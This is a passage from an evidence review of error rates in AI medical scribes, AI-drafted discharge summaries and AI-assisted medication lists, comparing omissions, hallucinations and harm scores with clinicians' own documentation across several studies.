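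Omissions depend heavily on the instructions given to the model. Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues, who all worked for the scribe vendor Tortus AI, tried 18 different set-ups on 25 consultations each, nearly all with a GPT-4 model from June 2023. With one set of instructions, the 25 notes had 24 major omissions. A revised set required the model to record all important negative answers and to state whether the patient had drug allergies, and major omissions fell to 10. In a separate series with a fixed output format, changes to the instructions cut major omissions from 61 to none. But when the developers had the model extract a list of facts before it wrote the note, major omissions rose from 24 to 47 and major hallucinations from 4 to 25.

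The experiments' overall per-sentence rates, 3.45% for omissions and 1.47% for hallucinations, are averages across good and bad set-ups, so they aren't the rates of any product a clinic could have bought, then or now. The individual experiments are more useful because they show that changing the template can affect the error rate as much as changing the product, so a clinic that lets its doctors customize their templates may have several error rates.

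### How notes written by people compare

Clinicians also make mistakes when they write notes. Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per note. In one of their own experiments, notes that clinicians wrote from consultation transcripts had slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes but fewer omissions.

The largest direct comparison is a Veterans Health Administration study led by Ashok Reddy. Eleven scribe tools and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses, wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. According to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), human notes scored higher in every case. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better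 Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* gives the average scores, which are out of 50:

| Simulated visit | Condition | Clinicians | AI scribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute low back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 |
| Chest pain | Clinician and patient masked | 42.2 | 34.8 |
| Heart failure, with nurse | None reported | 38.4 | 32.8 |
| Pharmacy consultation | Patient with an accent | Higher, not significantly | |
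| New patient | Both with an accent | Higher, not significantly | |

The raters scored ten qualities from 1 to 5, and the scribes did worse on all ten. The largest gap was in thoroughness, at 1.23 points, followed by organization and usefulness at just over one point each (HealthDay, 2026). A low thoroughness score usually means something is missing, so this fits the older studies in which most errors were omissions.

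*A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation* (Foo, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result on nearly the same scale. In four simulated Australian GP consultations, the GPs' own notes averaged 38 out of 50, and the notes from four scribes averaged between 40 and 45. The difference was not statistically significant, and much of it came from one of the three raters, who gave the GPs' notes an average of 27. The other two raters gave them averages of 46 and 40, in each case level with that rater's average for the lowest-scoring scribe.

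Reddy's clinicians wrote their notes from a recording and had no other task. The Australian GPs had to take a history, examine the patient, discuss a plan and type the note, as they would in an ordinary clinic. Their notes are therefore a more realistic baseline, although there were only four consultations. Neither study included a draft that a clinician had corrected in its comparison, although that is the version that should end up in the record.

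The Australian raters also found hallucinations in the GPs' notes, such as a plan for liver function tests when the GP had only told the patient "let's get some blood tests done". This counts as an addition, and therefore an error, whoever wrote it. But the GP knew which tests they meant, while a scribe would have had to guess. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes. Some of the hallucinations in the physicians' notes may be true details that the physicians never said aloud, in which case the real gap is wider than 11 percentage points.

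### Noise, masks, accents and interpreters

The back pain visit in Reddy's study suggests that background noise can ruin a scribe's note. Clinicians working from the same noisy recording got their highest score of the three visits with published scores, so the speech was audible. But only one visit had noise, and something else about it may have contributed. The evidence on masks is even weaker, because the scribes scored 7.4 points below the clinicians in the masked visit and 5.6 points below them in the heart failure visit, for which the reports mention no special difficulty.

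Scribes also scored lower than people in the two visits with accented speech. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but that is weak reassurance because only three people wrote notes for each visit, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Two recordings with actors also can't represent the range of accents in a clinic.

Side conversations and multiple speakers also made both transcripts and notes less accurate when Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) tested six products for *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*. They played the products four standard primary care visits with added interruptions, office noise and third-party speakers. They rated the notes good to excellent overall, but no product was consistently free of errors. Some products produced excellent notes from slightly faulty transcripts,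 and others did the reverse.

The type of clinic may affect the quality of a note as much as the quality of the audio does. Brunner and colleagues included translators, relatives and noisy intrusions in their simulated visits, and the 16 specialists gave the notes an average of 36.2 out of 50. Cardiologists, who rely on earlier scans and tests that these scribes could not see, gave the lowest scores, averaging 32.0. One cardiologist had asked the patient about a full list of illicit drugs, but the note left this out, so a later reader might assume that nobody had asked. The differences between specialties were not statistically significant. However, Fox and colleagues cite an NHS evaluation of four products in acute care in which accuracy varied with the clinical workflow and not with the product.

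In interpreted visits, the interpreter's mistakes can end up in the scribe's note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on five scripted visits in August 2025. Three medical students played a Spanish-speaking patient, an English-speaking clinician and an interpreter who made 20 deliberate mistakes. Of the 10 mistakes in interpreting the patient, 8 reached the first scribe's notes and all 10 reached the second's. Of the 10 in interpreting the clinician, 3 reached the first scribe's notes and 2 reached the second's, probably because the scribes could use the clinician's original English.

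In one visit, the clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, both possible signs of bleeding in the gut. The interpreter asked only about red blood, and the patient said no. Both notes recorded that the patient had neither. An English-speaking clinician would find nothing wrong with either note, since both match the question they asked and the answer they heard.

A note can be correct even when the patient was told something wrong. In one example, the clinician prescribed two Tylenol tablets every six hours, and the interpreter told the patient every four. Both scribes wrote six, so the researchers counted no error in the notes, but the patient would have gone home with the wrong instructions. To catch this, the clinician has to ask the patient to repeat the instructions before leaving. The scribes sometimes helped, as when one that officially supported Spanish recorded a child's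 wheezing that the interpreter had left out. The scripts contained only 20 mistakes, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference between patients' and clinicians' words is large.

### Frequent errors and harmful errors

Two of the older studies graded the severity of each class of error, so we can compare how common each class was with how much harm it could do. In the table, "serious" means rated "major" in Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues, and a physician score of 4 or 5 in Davis. In both studies, "hallucination" includes some wrong outputs as well as additions.

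| Study and type of error | Errors | Serious errors | Share serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues: omissions | 1,712 | 286 | 16.7% |
| Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues: hallucinations | 191 | 84 | 44% |
| Taylor and colleagues: omissions | 64 | 7 | 10.9% |
| Taylor and colleagues: hallucinations | 41 | 9 | 22.0% |
| Taylor and colleagues: accidental inclusions | 33 | 5 | 15.2% |

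In both studies, a hallucination was at least twice as likely to be serious as an omission, although the difference is uncertain in the Davis study because its numbers are small. The studies differ on which type produced more serious errors in total. Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues found 3.4 major omissions for every major hallucination, while the Davis physicians reported slightly more serious hallucinations than serious omissions.

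How each study looked for omissions probably explains much of this. Doctors in the first study checked whether each sentence of the transcript belonged in the note, while the Davis physicians had to rely on memory to identify what was missing. The first method can overcount omissions, since one missing fact may take up several sentences of conversation. Still, Anderson and colleagues checked notes against a prepared list of facts, and their results are closer to the first study's. They considered 13 errors capable of causing severe harm or death. Nine of these involved omissions, roughly the same share as among all errors. In one of the nine, two scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

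The only error rated potentially fatal was in the plan for a patient with pneumonia and sepsis. The clinician had ordered immediate admission and a specific dose of a named intravenous antibiotic. The free scribe's note said the team would consider admission and start antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection. This error is partly an omission, because the note left out the drug and dose, and partly a wrong output, because the note changed a firm order into a possibility.

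The class of an error is only a rough guide to its harm, and the fact it concerns often matters more. Invented dates were the fourth-largest group of errors in the 2026 audit, but the panel rated only 2 of the 44 as highly important, though 12 received the top grade on a separate severity rubric. The panel upheld only 14 errors in which the note recorded an option as a prescription or order, but rated 13 of them highly important. Dropped diagnoses were both common and important in the one product that produced them.

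There is less evidence on harm from misplaced text than from any other class of error. Misplaced text made up a quarter of the errors from one of the products Biro tested, and most of it is probably just a nuisance. But a sentence in the wrong place can change what a patient does. In the 2026 audit, one clinician warned a patient to get in touch urgently after any sudden weight gain, and Scribe A attached the warning to the instruction for booking a routine appointment. Fox and colleagues classed this as a wrong output, although every word of the warning might have been correct.

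## Errors in AI-drafted discharge summaries

Software that drafts a discharge summary starts from notes that many people wrote over several days, whereas a scribe summarizes one conversation, usually within minutes. Those notes include plans that nobody carried out and diagnoses that later tests ruled out, so a draft can be wrong even when every sentence in it matches something in the chart.

### What makes a chart hard to summarize

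Even a short stay produces far more text than a summary can hold. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) examined 30 stays at Stanford, with medians of five days and 12 progress notes. For each patient, senior physicians chose three facts that a good summary must contain, such as a new diagnosis or a change of treatment. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, included 48% of these facts when it received all the notes at once and 65% when it worked through them one by one. Some drafts contradicted a chosen fact, but omissions were more common.

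Models lose detail in long documents even when they aren't asked to shorten them. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) tested models that reworded existing clinical notes. In one set of results, the model kept only 31% of the facts in notes of more than 2,000 words, compared with 79% when it received the same notes in pieces. The share of correct statements fell slightly, from 90% to 87%.

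Some products may not use most of the chart. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an evaluation of an Epic tool that summarizes charts for clinicians across seven hospitals. On average, its summaries drew on 5.8% of the available notes. Many notes repeat each other, so this may not be a fault, but a reviewer can't tell from the summary what the other 94% contained. An automated detector also flagged 11.79% of the statements as unsupported, though the researchers had validated it on only five summaries. When they generated a summary twice, the two versions had the same meaning only 37.9% of the time, so a reviewer who has checked one version still has to check the next.

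Much of the repetition comes from clinicians who copy earlier notes and update them. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* reports that more than half of the text in over 100 million notes was duplicated. Copied text may do little harm to the drafts. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) added copied text to the records of 300 admissions until it made up as much as half of each record, and the hospital courses a model wrote from them were about as good as before. When they added AI-written summaries of earlier notes instead, rated accuracy was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with copied snippets. That difference is only about half the normal variation between runs, but a similar measure fell for all seven models they tested.

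Unconfirmed diagnoses were a clearer problem. Liu and colleagues chose a diagnosis that the record did not mention and added it to one note as a possibility. Their main model repeated the diagnosis in 24.6% of drafts when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was one that rarely does. These drafts nearly always kept it as a possibility, and the usual quality scores did not change. A clinician reviewed 24 cases and judged 14 of the added diagnoses to be unsupported. Seven of those reached the draft, and the clinician thought five were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. The study used fairly small models that hospitals can run themselves, so the rates may differ for the larger models in commercial products.

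A drafted summary can also give an outdated plan as the final one. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient whose doctor planned, at handover, to follow up laboratory results and advice from psychiatry. GPT-4 gave this as the final plan, although the note also recorded the final decision that the patient was safe to go home.

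Models confuse the order of events too. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), software turned mental health notes into timelines, and human reviewers found at least one timing error for 50 of the 52 notes. In 151 cases, the software linked a drug the patient was already taking to the admission date. In a discharge summary, that mistake would make a long-standing drug look new, and a GP might wonder whether to continue it.

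AI drafts can easily lose or invent the reason for a change in treatment. One Stanford draft reported that a patient had started apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, when doctors had switched the patient to it from another such drug, fondaparinux. The next doctor would not know to ask why the first drug was stopped. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, an AI summary attributed a higher dose of a diabetes drug to "worsening control". The dose was raised because the patient had tolerated the starting dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether control had worsened.

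Some facts are never recorded in the chart. *VeriFact* (2025) points out that clinicians who write a hospital course also rely on discussions with the team and at the bedside. A model has no access to these discussions, and neither does the GP who receives the summary, so the doctor who signs it may be the last person able to notice that something is missing.

### How the drafts compare with physicians' summaries

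The most informative comparison is *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), from the University of California, San Francisco. It covers 100 randomly selected hospital stays of three to six days. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, wrote a narrative from the notes of each stay. Twenty-two attending physicians rated these narratives and the physicians' originals without knowing which was which. For each stay, two hospital doctors checked both versions against the notes. They scored the potential harm of each error, and of each summary as a whole, from 0 (none) to 7 (death).

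| | AI summaries | Physicians' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Omissions per summary | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Average harm score per error | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Average harm score per summary | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Errors scored 4 or more, in all 100 summaries | 6 | 5 |
| Summaries scored 4 or more overall | 1 | 0 |

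Omissions accounted for about four-fifths of the difference in errors between the AI and physician summaries. Hallucinations were no more common in the AI summaries, although some of the physicians' "hallucinations" may have been facts that nobody had written down.

The AI summaries scored more than twice as high for overall harm, although their average error was about as harmful as a physician's. Both results can be true because the average harm per error doesn't reflect how many errors a summary contains, and each extra error is another chance for the reader to go wrong. Multiplying the number of errors by their average harm gives 3.9 points per AI summary (2.91 × 1.35) and 2.4 per physician's summary (1.82 × 1.34). These totals are only a rough guide, since an error scored 4 isn't exactly four times as bad as one scored 1. They also needn't match the overall scores, which reviewers gave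 separately to each summary as a whole.

Nearly all the extra errors were minor. The AI summaries contained 109 more errors than the physicians' but only one more with a score of 4 or higher, the level at which reviewers saw potential for permanent harm.

Reviewers found the AI summaries more concise and coherent but had no clear preference between the two versions. A summary can therefore leave out more and still read well, so a doctor's general impression of a draft is a poor test of whether it is complete. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians edited less of the AI text than of text their colleagues wrote (31.5% against 44.8%).

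A larger study in London was more favourable to AI. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a comparison of 1,294 hospital stays, half of them with summaries drafted by GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports that 26.2% of the AI summaries scored 3 or more for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, against 45.1% of clinicians' summaries. For the plan and requested actions, 26.8% of AI summaries and 51.5% of clinicians' summaries scored 3 or more. The study came from the same research centre as the pilot in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*. Doctors in that pilot refused to sign one of nine test drafts, which is compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from 2% to 43%.

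The two studies' results may differ because the London clinicians wrote worse summaries, or because the reviewers used the harm scale differently. In San Francisco, each patient had both an AI summary and a physician's, while in London each patient had only one. Comparing AI drafts with doctors' summaries helps a hospital decide whether to adopt the tool, but to plan review it needs the error rate of the AI drafts. In London, more than a quarter of the AI drafts scored 3 or higher.

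Epic's drafting tool wrote discharge summaries nearly as well as physicians at a Dutch university hospital. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries from April 2025, when the tool used GPT-4o. Two blinded clinicians from a pool of eight rated each pair. Median correctness was 5 out of 5 for both versions, and median completeness was 4.5 for the AI and 5 for physicians.

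The difference in trust ratings was larger, with both reviewers trusting 85.3% of the AI summaries and 95.5% of the physicians'. Both rejected nine AI summaries (3.1%) and no physician summaries. Of the twenty AI summaries that scored 2 or less for completeness, ten lacked part of the clinical course and nine lacked part of the management plan.

Length may explain some of these omissions. The AI summaries ranged from 68 to 176 words, while the physicians' ranged from 40 to 966. A tool that writes about the same amount for every patient will probably leave out more from a complicated stay.

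The reviewers in the Dutch study reported no hallucinations, but they could not open the patients' charts, so they had no way to recognize a plausible but wrong test result. They could notice an omission only if the text seemed incomplete or the other version included the missing fact. The study is therefore better evidence of how well the summaries read than of how accurate they were.

### Where errors appear in the summary

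Williams and colleagues recorded the location of each error in AI-drafted summaries of 100 emergency department visits. None of the patients was admitted to hospital, and the models worked from a single doctor's note for each visit. Of the 100 summaries by the better model, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, 33 had no errors, 42 contained hallucinations, 47 had omissions and 10 contained inaccuracies.

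Most hallucinations were in the plan or in a section for other events. Eleven described outpatient follow-up that nobody had arranged, such as appointments with rheumatology and neurology. Another seven were warnings about when to return to hospital. These were often sensible, but a later reader would assume that a doctor had given them to the patient. In the visit notes that Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues studied, major hallucinations were also most common in the plan.

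Omissions were most common in the physical examination (20 summaries) and the history of the current problem (10 summaries). The missing facts included a heart murmur, a cut on the patient's left side and a concern about a paracetamol overdose.

Fifteen hallucinations came from the way the study prepared the notes. Software had removed some clinical words along with identifying details, and GPT-4 filled the gaps with guesses such as "headache". Hospital drafts based on complete notes wouldn't have this problem. Without these errors and the invented follow-up instructions and return warnings, 47% of the summaries would have been error-free. But testing on single notes can't reveal the mistakes that arise when a model combines notes from several days.

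Charts also contain many abbreviations, which a model can expand wrongly. In a trial at a paediatric emergency department, described in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), doctors caught only 6 of 22 such errors.

### The Stanford pilot

After their test on 30 patients, Grolleau and colleagues put their drafting system, MedAgentBrief, into daily use. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, and wrote each hospital course in three stages:

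1. The model wrote a first draft from the admission history and examination and the most recent progress note.
2. It went through the remaining progress notes in chronological order, added important information and tagged each new statement with the note it came from.
3. A final pass looked for unsupported statements and turned the tags into citations.

The citations make additions and wrong outputs quicker to check, because a doctor who doubts a statement can open the cited note instead of searching the chart. They don't help with omissions, since a missing fact has no citation.

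*MedAgentBrief development and prospective real-world evaluation of an LLM-based hospital course summarizer* reports on ten weeks of use in one medical unit, from August to October 2025. Each day, 11 hospital physicians received new drafts by email and could use, edit or ignore them. The final summaries for 219 of 384 discharged patients (57%) included AI text.

In feedback on 100 unedited drafts, the physicians reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. They saw no potential for harm in 88 drafts and potential for mild harm in 11, though they thought the harm unlikely in 9 of those. They rated one draft as likely to cause moderate harm.

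That draft said that the patient had stopped intravenous antibiotics and moved to oral ones. It left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course, and was taking the oral antibiotics to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* reports that independent reviewers later decided the draft posed no risk. But a GP reading it could reasonably think that the original infection still needed treatment, and might stop the tablets once the infection seemed to have cleared. Every statement in the draft was correct, so a reviewer could find the problem only by knowing why the patient was taking the tablets.

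Other omissions were less serious. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* lists three common kinds: plans for stable long-term conditions, uncertainty about the diagnosis, and details the draft mentioned but did not emphasize enough. Not every doctor would count the last kind as an omission, so the 25% figure partly reflects how broadly the reviewers defined omissions.

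These ratings may make the drafts look safer than they were. Physicians rated 88 of the 219 drafts they used but only 12 of the 165 they didn't use. If they ignored some drafts because of errors, those errors are mostly missing from the results. The physicians also had no instruction to reread the chart. The unit's patients were less severely ill than those on many hospital wards.

Physicians thought the drafts saved them much more time than the logs showed. More than 65% of those surveyed reported saving time, and nearly a third estimated that they saved over 15 minutes per summary. Of the seven physicians with available logs, five became faster and two became slower. The largest drop in a physician's median time was 2.9 minutes, from 10.7 to 7.8, which was not statistically significant, and the largest increase was 1.5 minutes. The Stanford researchers suggest that correcting a draft felt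 like less work than writing a summary from scratch. A hospital that plans review around physicians' own estimates could therefore overestimate how much time they have to spare.

April Liang, one of the researchers, found the drafts especially helpful for complex patients she met shortly before discharge. In one case, the draft drew her attention to anaemia, which was not the main reason for the stay but which the patient's GP needed to know about. But doctors are also least likely to notice omissions in the drafts for these patients.

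### Low average harm and light review

Most of these studies found low average harm, which might suggest a quick read is enough. The table shows how much evidence supports that conclusion.

| Setting | Model | AI summaries rated | Harm or trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, emergency visits | GPT-4 (June 2023) | 100 | Average 0.57 out of 7 per error; three errors scored 4 or more |
| San Francisco, hospital stays | GPT-4 Turbo | 100 | Average 0.84 out of 7 per summary; six errors scored 4 or more |
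| Groningen, hospital stays | GPT-4o | 292 | Both reviewers rejected 3.1% |
| London, hospital stays | GPT-4o mini | 645 | 26.2% scored 3 or more for the clinical summary |
| Stanford, hospital stays | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | One draft rated likely to cause moderate harm |

These models are all at least a generation old, so current products probably make fewer errors. But newer models still work from notes that may conflict or be incomplete. Omissions were more common than hallucinations with both GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, so that pattern is more likely to hold than any single error rate.

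An average can hide a severe error among many trivial ones. Williams and colleagues list 122 errors by GPT-4, with an average harm score of 0.57. One of these scored 6, because GPT-4 filled in a redacted diagnosis as vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the patient had migraine. Without that error, the average would fall only to about 0.53. The error was a hallucination, the type with the lowest average harm in the study, so a hospital that set priorities by average harm would have checked for it last.

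A summary's overall score can also hide a severe error. In the San Francisco study of hospital stays, five errors in the physicians' summaries scored 4 or more, yet none of those summaries scored that high overall.

Samples of 100 can also miss rare errors. No physician in the Stanford pilot reported potential for severe harm, but even in a random sample, zero cases in 100 would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. At the pilot's pace, the unit discharges about 1,950 patients a year, so 3% would mean nearly 60 summaries a year. In San Francisco, one AI summary in 100 scored 4 or more overall, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 5%.

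Many of the hospital stays were also fairly simple to summarize. Those in San Francisco lasted no more than six days, and the median in London was three days. A patient who spends a month under several teams has more notes, abandoned plans and changes of treatment, so the averages are a poor guide to such stays.

There is still a reasonable argument for light review, because physicians' summaries in San Francisco had almost as many serious errors as the AI's, and hospitals routinely send out physicians' summaries without a second check. But physicians have to look through the chart to write a summary, and may notice, for example, that nobody booked a follow-up scan. They may never search the chart if they only skim an AI draft. None of these studies measured how often that search prevents harm.

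Low average harm justifies spending less time on wording and minor details, but it doesn't justify reviewing the draft without the chart. Five of the six AI errors in the San Francisco study that could have caused permanent harm were omissions, which a doctor is unlikely to find by reading only the draft.

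## Errors in AI-assisted medication lists and reconciliation

An AI-drafted medication list can contain two kinds of error. In a copying error, the draft differs from the record it came from. In a source error, the draft matches the record, but the record differs from what the patient takes, so even a careful check against the chart can miss it.

An invented example shows why the two need different checks. A 74-year-old man took apixaban, an anticoagulant, for six months after a clot in his leg. In June a hospital clinic told him to stop, and he did. The clinic's letter reached his GP as a scan, and nobody removed apixaban from his repeat prescriptions. The pharmacy's record also showed apixaban, because the pharmacy had filled the GP's prescription in May. In July he came into hospital with pneumonia, and software drafted his medication list from both records.

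| Draft list | GP record | Pharmacy record | What he takes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban 5 mg twice a day | Same | Same | None since June | Source error |
| Amlodipine 10 mg once a day | 5 mg | 5 mg | 5 mg | Copying error |
| No aspirin | None | None | 75 mg a day, bought without a prescription | Source error |

A reviewer who compares the draft with the two records will correct the amlodipine and approve the apixaban. If the ward then prescribes the apixaban, the patient will get an anticoagulant he no longer needs on top of aspirin, which also raises the risk of bleeding. The pharmacy has an entry for apixaban only because the GP prescribed it, so the two records don't independently confirm each other. The dates are one clue that he may have stopped taking it, since a month's supply from May would have run out before July. Asking him what he takes is simpler and could also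 reveal the aspirin, which neither record shows.

### What AI does in each of the three tasks

All 94 studies that Petch reviewed dealt with the first of the three tasks, building the medication history. Of the 72 that used written text, 57 extracted details such as dose and frequency, but only 28 linked each detail to a particular drug. Only nine identified changes, such as a stopped drug or a new dose. Software that can't identify changes could find "apixaban" and "5 mg" in the clinic's letter but miss the instruction to stop the drug.

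Only two also covered the second task, finding discrepancies. Ordinary software can compare two lists if both use standard drug names, which may be why researchers have done so little with AI on this task. A language model could help more when one list is free text, or when the dose changes weekly because a patient is gradually coming off steroids.

None automated the third task, resolving discrepancies, which depends on what the prescriber intended. A blood pressure drug may be missing from the ward's orders because the patient's blood pressure was low or because the doctor forgot it, and the two lists look the same either way. Petch points out that records rarely capture the prescriber's intention, so researchers also have few examples to train a model on.

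Of the 94 studies, 93 developed or tested models on stored data, and the other was a usability study. Some hospitals use commercial products in live care. Carle Health, a US hospital group, uses AI to convert outside medication histories into entries in its electronic record. According to Healthcare IT News' *AI-powered med history system improves care, reduces work at Carle Health*, Carle's staff consult the outside history for 99% of high-risk patients, against an average of 77% among the supplier's comparable customers. NUHS (2026), a hospital group in Singapore, announced a platform for reconciliation, triage and prescription checking, tasks that together take its pharmacists 850 hours a week. These figures don't measure accuracy. Detailed error rates come mainly from stored records, synthetic patients and simulated interviews.

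### Copying from structured records

*Serialisation Strategy Matters* (Pator, 2026) measured copying errors using simulated records for 200 patients. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, listed each patient's active drugs from four layouts of the same record: raw data, a table, plain sentences and a timeline. Over the 4,000 runs, BioMistral-7B never produced a usable list. The table gives the best layout for each of the other four models. The number in most model names is the size in billions of parameters.

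| Model | Active drugs listed | Listed drugs that were correct | Perfect lists (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion) | 66.7% | 76.2% | 66 |
| Mistral-7B | 90.3% | 93.2% | 153 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.5% | 95.1% | 173 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.3% | 100% | 196 |

Omissions were more common than invented drugs in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and layout that gave usable output, and equally common in the other. Some of the drugs counted as invented were correct, because Pator required an exact match and a correct drug with its code attached counted as both an invention and an omission.

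The smaller models levelled off at about 7 to 10 active drugs. Mistral-7B listed 96% of active drugs for patients with one, but 24% for patients with 11. The length of a patient's history made no difference, so the models apparently had trouble writing long lists rather than reading long records. Llama-3.3-70B stayed nearly perfect up to 16 drugs, the most any patient had. The missing drugs included common ones. When Mistral-7B worked from raw data, it left out hydrochlorothiazide, a standard blood pressure drug, for 34 of the 53 patients with an active prescription for it.

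The layout of the input also mattered. Mistral-7B listed 66.8% of active drugs when given raw data and 90.3% when given sentences that grouped the active drugs under a heading. A hospital that buys a finished product usually can't see which layout it uses, and a software update could change the layout.

Llama-3.3-70B was released in late 2024, and today's leading models are much stronger, so they are unlikely to stop at ten drugs. Hospitals that run small models on their own computers to protect privacy could still face this limit. They should test on patients who take ten or more drugs, because the median patient in this test had five and an average over all patients can hide the problem.

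But a near-perfect score here is weak evidence that a model can handle real medication lists. The record labelled every prescription as active or not, and those labels were also the answer key, so a simple database query would have got every answer right. If the man in the example had been one of the 200, a model that correctly left out apixaban would have lost marks.

### Copying from real discharge summaries

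Real text is harder to copy. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, to turn the medication lists in about 300,000 hospital discharge summaries into tables. Three doctors compared a sample of 171 lists of each type with the original text.

| | Drugs taken before admission | Drugs at discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Single entries correct | 99.3% | 97.2% |
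| Whole lists correct | 95.4% | 84.8% |
| Omissions | 11 | 21 |
| Wrong details or changed meaning | 5 | 17 |
| Additions | 1 | 7 |

The error counts include some duplicates because two doctors checked 50 of the lists. About 15% of discharge lists had at least one error, even though 97.2% of entries were accurate. The per-list rate is more useful because a reviewer approves a whole list.

Omissions were again the most common error, though wrong details were nearly as common at discharge. In one list, the model turned a single dose of furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, into a daily dose with no end date. In another, it left out insulin that the patient needed in varying amounts. The furosemide error would be harder to notice from the list alone, because many patients take the drug every day.

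The doctors marked 19% of entries on admission lists and 24% on discharge lists as ambiguous, and the researchers left these out of the accuracy figures. Many of these entries had no drug strength in the original, and the doctors disagreed about whether to mark such entries as ambiguous or correct. Excluding them was reasonable in a test of copying, but on a ward somebody still has to find the missing strength before the patient can have the drug.

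### How often the records disagree

Schwethelm and colleagues also compared the extracted admission lists with the lists that emergency department staff had made, using the 112,294 admissions that had both. They matched drugs by active ingredient and found that about 74% of the drugs on the extracted lists were also on the emergency department lists, and about 73% of those on the emergency department lists were also on the extracted ones.

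The researchers warn that this does not measure extraction accuracy. The model copied more than 99% of entries correctly, so copying errors can explain only a small part of the gap. Staff may have made the lists at different times or used names that the software failed to match, but some of the gap must come from incomplete histories. *REAMINAS*, a study of emergency admissions, lists reasons why histories taken at admission are often incomplete: patients may be too ill to answer, their records may be missing, and staff can't reach the GP at night or at weekends.

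Outpatient notes and coded medication histories also disagree. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (Jiang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared 27,552 drug mentions in clinic notes with the same patients' coded medication histories. Only 16.7% of the mentions had an entry under the same drug name for the same visit. The share rose to 90.2% when the researchers also accepted matches on ingredient or broad drug type, and entries within 30 days of the note.

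The true level of agreement is probably between those figures. The strict rule counts a delay in updating the record as a disagreement, while the loose rule can match two different drugs, such as warfarin in a note and apixaban in an entry.

A language model had also compiled most of the mentions. In a random check of 1,000, only 582 were usable mentions of a drug. Of those, 92% had the right label for the drug, but only 53% had the right label for what happened to it, such as a start or a stop. If other software performs similarly, a drafted list may name the right drugs but be unreliable about which ones the patient has stopped.

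### Recording an interview with the patient

A conversation with the patient can correct a source error if the software records the conversation correctly. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested this kind of recording with ten pharmacists, who played both clinician and patient in 100 simulated interviews. The clinician wore camera glasses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the medication history from the video. Two other pharmacists prepared and checked the reference histories, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then repeated the test with only the audio.

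| Field | Number checked | Correct with video | Correct with audio alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, date of birth and allergies | 300 | 96% | 91% |
| Drug name | 372 | 98% | 80% |
| Strength and form | 372 | 97% | 28% |
| Dosing directions | 372 | 99% | 91% |
| Reason for taking the drug | 372 | 99% | 99% |
| Clinical notes | 372 | 98% | 99% |
| All fields | 2,160 | 98% | 81% |

With video, there were 46 errors, of which 36 were wrong entries and 10 were omissions. With audio alone, there were 410 errors, of which 52 were wrong entries and 358 were omissions. Video helped mostly because people rarely read out the strength printed on a medication box. The error count for audio alone may be somewhat too high, because the researchers had refined their instructions to the model using only video.

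The camera changes what a reviewer has to look for. With audio alone, 87% of the errors were omissions, and many of these would be visible as empty or "unknown" fields. With video, 78% of the errors were wrong entries, which look as complete as correct ones. For example, the software recorded dutasteride with tamsulosin, a combination for an enlarged prostate, as solifenacin with tamsulosin. It also recorded a drug meant to be taken when required as one or two tablets at night. The software saved pictures of the packaging and a transcript, so a reviewer could check such entries without watching the whole recording.

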